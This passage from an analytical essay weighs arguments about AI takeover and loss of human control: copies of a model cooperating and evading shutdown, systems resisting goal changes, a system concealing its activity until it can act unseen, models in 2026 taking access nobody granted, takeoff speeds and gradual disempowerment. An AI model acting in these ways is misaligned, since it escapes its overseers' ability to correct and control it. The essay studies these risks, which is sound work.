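Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people do with their forests. Wanting the land was enough for people to endanger gorillas, even without hating them. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains much more intelligent machines, which he calls the gorilla problem.

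Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, sets out a similar worry in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). In his "second species argument", people build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. These systems are autonomous agents with large-scale goals that conflict with people's, and they end up in control of humanity's future. The argument does not depend on anyone underestimating the systems.

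The comparison with gorillas is loose, because gorillas did not build people, test them or decide which ones to keep. A person alone in a forest is also no match for a gorilla. People came to control the planet through tools, language and cooperation that built up over thousands of generations, so a single system that was cleverer than any person might still be weak. But it wouldn't have to build its own culture, because it would have trained on human culture.

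Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that systems no cleverer than people could win by weight of numbers. Training a model takes vastly more computation than running it, so the computers that trained it can afterwards run a great many copies. If training took $C$ operations and each copy needs $q$ operations a second, the same amount of computation runs

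$$N = \frac{C}{q \times 3.15\times10^{7}}$$

copies for a year, since a year has about 31.5 million seconds. With $C = 10^{30}$ and $q = 10^{14}$, $N$ is about 320 million. Karnofsky's own estimate is several hundred million. If the copies shared an aim hostile to people, he thinks, they could work together, gather resources and set themselves up somewhere that people could not easily shut down.

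The number of copies depends heavily on the inputs. If training took a thousand times less computation and each copy still needed as much to run, there would be 320,000 copies, which is more like the workforce of a large company than a rival population. Karnofsky's argument still makes underestimation more worrying, because a company that mistakes its model for an ordinary assistant has a commercial reason to run as many copies as customers will pay for. The Hugging Face attack showed that cooperating copies can do much more than one copy alone.

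In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who also co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, argues that natural selection operates wherever things vary, pass on their traits and differ in how successfully they spread. AI systems meet these conditions because developers copy and adapt the ones that do well. Competition between companies, and between armies, would favour systems that get results with little human supervision, and people would gradually hand over more decisions. This argument doesn't depend on any particular system outcompeting people.

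Suppose that lightly supervised systems start with a share $x_0$ of the market, and that their use grows by a factor of $1+g$ each quarter relative to closely supervised ones. After $n$ quarters their share $x$ satisfies

$$\frac{x}{1-x} = \frac{x_0}{1-x_0}\,(1+g)^n$$

If the AI systems start with 1 per cent of the market, an advantage of 10 per cent a quarter gives them half of it after twelve years, while an advantage of 50 per cent a quarter does so in under three.

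However, selection favours whatever buyers reward, and they may reward obedience. Farmers have bred cattle for docility for thousands of years, and few customers want an assistant that spends their money on its own projects. But AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* warns that safer systems may not be cheaper, more profitable or more popular. Buyers also can't select against a trait they can't see, such as an undetected ability.

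### Whether the system would want anything

A very capable system with no aims would not compete with anyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that aims of some kind come with the ability to do long tasks. MIRI's *The Problem* gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which always plays to win and finds another plan if an opponent blocks one. A system needs the same persistence to finish a months-long project despite many obstacles, including people who try to switch it off or change its goal. Money, computing power and freedom from interference would help it achieve almost any goal.

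Stockfish is also evidence for the other side of the argument. It plays relentlessly but has never tried to get more computers, because it searches only for moves within the game. AI Impacts observes that horses are useful without zealously pursuing any one outcome, and are probably more useful because of this. Developers might likewise be able to build systems that complete long tasks without pursuing goals beyond them.

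The break-ins of 2026 fall in between. The models took things that nobody had given them, but apparently to finish an assigned task. This is good evidence that persistence at a task can bring a system into conflict with people, and much weaker evidence that a system would seek lasting control.

Premise 4 can also hold because of how people use the system. A government, company or criminal group that is first to discover what an underestimated model can do has a strong incentive to use it against rivals. Everyone except the model's users would then lose out.

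### How large the surprise would have to be

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, gives a rough way to express a surprise in months of progress. If the horizon doubles every $T$ months and the true horizon is $k$ times the developer's estimate, the estimate is out by

$$s = T\log_2 k$$

months. With a doubling time of four months, a fourfold underestimate equals eight months of trend. The developer has released today a model that it expected to have in eight months' time.

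| True horizon divided by the estimate | If the horizon doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 4 | 8 months | 14 months |
| 16 | 16 months | 28 months |

Errors of this size are plausible. Near the top of METR's scale, chance alone could produce results anywhere from 22 to 58 hours, a range equal to more than five months of progress at the trend rate. However, the horizon mainly measures software tasks, so a fourfold error there could accompany a much smaller or larger error in persuasion or strategy.

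Whether eight months is enough depends on what else happens in that time. Suppose that the best rival systems are $l$ months behind what the developer believes its model can do. If progress continues at the same pace, they match the underestimated model after $s + l$ months. Suppose also that people need $r$ months to notice the mistake and act on it, and that the system or its users need $w$ months to secure an advantage that nobody can reverse. As a first approximation, people lose permanently only if

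$$w < r \quad\text{and}\quad w < s + l$$

If the surprise is eight months and the lead is four, rivals take a year to catch up. If people respond within six months, the rest of that year doesn't help the system. If the surprise is two months and the lead is one, rivals catch up in three months even if nobody notices.

In the cases from 2026, people took about two to seven months to notice an unexpected ability or a break-in. Acting on the discovery can take even longer when the product is already widely used. Thalidomide stayed on sale in West Germany for four years. But a developer can stop a model on its own servers within hours if it knows it should.

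Nobody has a good figure for $w$. Copying a model's weights to a stranger's computer might take hours, and cornering the market for one metal, as in the trading firm scenario, might take weeks. Gaining lasting control of energy, weapons or food would involve factories, land and many people, and probably take much longer than a few months. So an eight-month surprise could well be enough to cause a serious and irreversible loss in one industry or country, but it seems short for defeating everyone.

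Any delay would matter more if progress were faster. The best systems' horizons would grow by a factor of 2.8 during a six-month response if they doubled every four months, and by a factor of 8 if they doubled every two.

### The width of the human range

The effect of a surprise also depends on how good the system was beforehand. Eight months of unexpected progress makes little difference to a contest with people if the system is still far worse than they are afterwards, or was already far better. It matters most if it takes the system from losing to most professionals to beating all of them.

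Yudkowsky has long argued that the range of human ability is narrow because people have nearly the same brains. The gap between an ordinary person and a great scientist seems large to people, but he argues that it is tiny compared with the gap between a person and a chimpanzee. MIRI points out that Go programs took about a year to go from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. At that pace, a system eight months more advanced than its designers expected would exceed their estimate by two-thirds of the range.

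Chess took much longer. A computer first beat a grandmaster in a regular tournament in 1988, and none beat the world champion in a match until 1997. Those nine years gave people plenty of time to see what was coming, whereas eight months is only about 7 per cent of that. AI has also improved gradually at programming. In 2021 Yudkowsky thought that Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, had appeared suddenly and was surprisingly good. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought it was still almost useless and expected steady improvement. METR's horizons for software have risen from minutes to many hours without one dominant leap, which fits Christiano's expectation better.

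### Yudkowsky and Christiano on takeoff

Their disagreement about Codex was part of a larger one about takeoff, the period in which AI's influence on the world grows from small to overwhelming. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, as summarised by AI Impacts, defines a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes to days, a moderate one as months or years, and a slow one as decades or centuries.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that takeoff would be continuous because a slightly worse version of a powerful system is easier to build than the system itself. He expected that somebody would build the worse version first and that it would already transform the world. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards. The world economy grows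 by about 3 per cent a year and takes more than twenty years to double, whereas doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year.

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay and then debated it with its author (transcript in Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He objected that having most of a technology doesn't bring most of its effects. No earlier cryptocurrency, he argued, had 95 per cent of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. His main example was the chimpanzee, which has at least 95 per cent of the human brain's "tech" but nothing like 10 per cent of humanity's effect on the planet. Evolution selected human brains for tasks such as making hand axes and outwitting other people, but the same brains could also build nuclear power stations. He gave this as a reason to think that some small changes to a mind have enormous effects, and that AI developers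 might come across one.

Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for usefulness. A quality that nobody is optimising can change very quickly, but AI developers work directly on usefulness. If general intelligence is valuable, he argued, they will build weak forms of it early and improve them step by step. Yudkowsky replied that AI could differ from evolution in this way, but that Christiano had not shown that it would.

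*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* gives another reason to distrust the comparison. Evolution starts every brain from scratch, and for most of history nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Once people could pass on what they knew, culture advanced perhaps 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers don't discard a model's learning after every small adjustment, so they have no equally large bottleneck to remove. They may have smaller ones, such as the fixed weights of a finished model, which mean that most of what one copy works out during a task is lost unless the harness saves it. Removing that limit could produce a jump, though probably a much smaller one than human culture did.

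They also disagreed about AI systems that improve AI. Christiano expected systems that are mediocre at this to come before systems that are great at it. Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, where an almost imperceptible improvement in the reactor can turn a reaction that dies out into one that grows. If each generation of neutrons is $m$ times as large as the last, then after 10,000 generations, $m = 0.999$ leaves less than a ten-thousandth of the original neutrons, while $m = 1.001$ multiplies them about 22,000 times.

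Christiano's own account of the feedback isn't slow either. He imagined AI doubling the speed of all AI research, doubling it again after another six months, then again after three. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to

$$6 + 3 + 1.5 + \dots = 12 \text{ months}$$

Some practical limit would break the pattern before then, but a government that needed two years to pass a law would be too late in this version too. Ngo similarly argues in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that Christiano's continuous takeoff is so much faster than any mainstream view that settling the dispute would change little about safety work. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano himself gives a fast takeoff a probability of about a third.

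The disagreement that matters most for premise 5 is about warnings. Christiano expects weaker systems to be widely used and very profitable before anyone can build one capable of taking over, so people would have had practice and rivals would be close behind. Yudkowsky expects regulations and slow-moving institutions to keep those weaker systems from having much visible effect. He adds that a system able to hide 95 per cent of its activity would wait until it could hide everything, because being caught would ruin its plans. This argument applies only if the system has hostile aims and judges its own chances well, in which case people might get no final warning before it acts.

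Yudkowsky and Christiano found it hard to agree on a prediction that would separate their views, but they did compare forecasts for the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI system winning gold by 2025 at 16 per cent or more. Christiano put it below 8 per cent, and the chance of a system solving the hardest problem at 4 per cent. Willison (2025) notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the Google and OpenAI systems that won gold that year each scored 35 points out of 42 and failed only the sixth and last problem.

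When an event happens that one person thought twice as likely as another did, the odds double in the first person's favour. An observer who had considered the two equally credible should therefore have favoured Yudkowsky two to one after the result. That is modest evidence, and it concerns how fast AI was improving in mathematics, not whether a takeoff would be sudden.

### Sudden jumps in older technologies

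History offers a way to check how often technology leaps ahead of its trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020, measures a leap by how many years early it came:

$$\text{size of jump} = \frac{\text{new record} - \text{last record}}{\text{past progress per year}} - \text{years since the last record}$$

If a record of 600 units had been rising by 2 units a year, reaching 800 would normally take a hundred years. Reaching it in five would be a jump of 95 years.

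The researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years of progress, from 63 events. Many of these were in records too sparse or irregular to show a clear trend. Only ten events caused a jump of more than a century of progress that was clearly outside the earlier trend, and 12 of the 38 trends contained at least one such jump.

The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 32 per cent is at best an upper limit for technology in general. *a prior for technological discontinuities* surveyed 50 technologies and found 12 with big jumps. It estimated that about four of the 50, or 8 per cent, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard.

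Few of the ten events gave anyone power over others. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. The atomic bomb is the clearest exception. Over a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, and the first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. The United States was the only country to have them for four years, but it did not use that lead to take control of its rivals. American aims and the small number of bombs may explain this better than the value of the lead does.

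Some jumps came from gradual improvements that passed a threshold. As Grace explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), planes had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't speed up Atlantic crossings until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown managed it in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the best liner. AI systems could cross a similar threshold. They already work quickly, don't tire and are cheap to copy, but these advantages are worth little in a job where they make too many mistakes to work alone. Once they are reliable enough, all these advantages would take effect at once. Someone tracking the error rate could see this coming, just as someone watching rockets improve could have foreseen that the first intercontinental missiles would be much faster than aircraft.

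Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with faster progress afterwards. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen the change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a developer that discovers an eight-month surprise shouldn't assume that the old trend will resume.

The study covered two trends in AI, chess ratings and errors in recognising images, and found no jump equal to ten years of progress in either. This is only partly reassuring, because ten years is far too coarse a measure for a field that moves so quickly. If horizons double every four months, ten years of progress is a billionfold increase. An unexpected jump of eight months' progress could matter a great deal but would not appear in the study.

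### Why ability may not bring power

AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that a more capable system would win. One is that some tasks leave little room to do better than people already do. A perfect player can't beat a competent one at noughts and crosses. Similarly, if the available evidence makes one candidate 70 per cent likely to win each of a hundred elections, even a perfect forecaster will name only about 70 of the winners, so a machine could improve only slightly on an expert who names 66. Other tasks leave more room, as Claude Mythos Preview showed when it found a 27-year-old software flaw.

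To outcompete people, a system must also outperform those who have good tools, including other AI systems. A model that outperforms an unaided lawyer may do no better than a lawyer who uses the same model. But access to the model protects people less when they underestimate it, because they may not know what to ask it for.

Intelligence is only one resource, and AI systems start without money, property or legal standing, so they would have to earn, borrow or steal what people already have. AI Impacts adds that the argument from superior competence seems to apply equally to corporations, which can do far more than any individual, and asks why they haven't taken over. This may partly be because corporations consist of people who can refuse to cooperate, and because other corporations and governments hold them in check. A corporation run by copies of a model would lack that internal check but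 still face the external ones.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case that a system's ability does not by itself give it power. They distinguish inventing a method from building products on it, which is slower, and from adopting those products, which is slower still. Electric motors brought factories little benefit for decades, until owners rebuilt the factories to suit them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to adopt AI similarly slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and they think people can withhold power from a system however capable it is. A system would have to prove reliable in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with major ones, which would give people many chances to find its faults.

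This is a strong objection to the idea that a system becomes powerful as soon as it becomes able, but it is weaker when a system takes access nobody gave it, as the models did in 2026. Slow adoption also delays warnings as well as harm, as Yudkowsky pointed out. If companies use AI only for minor jobs, the public sees only minor effects while the AI's abilities keep growing. A record of reliable work is evidence of how a system behaves with the powers it has had, but it may not show what the system could do with more.

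Other AI systems might restrain an outlier. If several companies have models of similar strength, each can use its own to look for attacks and to bid against the others' models. How well this works depends on $s + l$, the time rivals need to catch up, and on whom their models protect. A competing company's model protects that company, which may have no interest in protecting others. Rivals that use similar tests may also have underestimated their models. Many companies would then have given their models too much access at once, and no single system would be an outlier.

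### Losing influence without a surprise

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if everyone knew exactly what AI systems could do. It says institutions have usually served at least some human needs because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures spread through people who choose what to repeat. As AI takes over these roles, institutions would need people less and have less reason to serve them.

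Suppose a government gets 60 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would quickly empty its treasury. If AI replaces most workers and that share falls to 10 per cent, the same strike would cost the government little. People may still have the vote, but they would have lost one of the means earlier generations used to win and keep it. Governments that live on oil revenue can grow rich without depending much on their citizens' work, and many of them have given their citizens little say.

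Each step could make sense for whoever takes it. A company that kept people in jobs that AI did better would lose customers, and a country that did so might fall behind its rivals. Losses in one area also make losses in another harder to resist. People with less economic power have less political influence, so they would find it harder to pass laws that protected their place in the economy.

The argument needs neither premise 1 nor the version of premise 4 in which a system seeks power. It holds even if developers know their models' abilities perfectly. It also changes premise 5. People may notice the decline early and still fail to stop it, because anyone who holds back alone will fall behind. Better tests and safer release decisions would help little.

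This scenario also depends on other assumptions. AI has to become good enough and cheap enough to replace people in nearly every role that gives them bargaining power, which Narayanan and Kapoor would expect to take decades. People would also have to fail to use the laws, property and votes they still have. Societies have supported large groups that do little paid work, such as pensioners, who have kept a good deal of political influence. But pensioners are the parents of people whose work the state still needs, and vote alongside them, so their case may not show what would happen if the state needed hardly anyone's work.

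Underestimation could speed the process up. A company may set out to automate routine decisions with a model it thinks is mediocre, and later find that the model has become better than the managers who supervise it. The managers would then approve whatever it proposes, because they no longer know enough to object. If this happened in many companies and ministries within a few years, people could lose control over important decisions through many small errors, though they would never have agreed to give up that control all at once.
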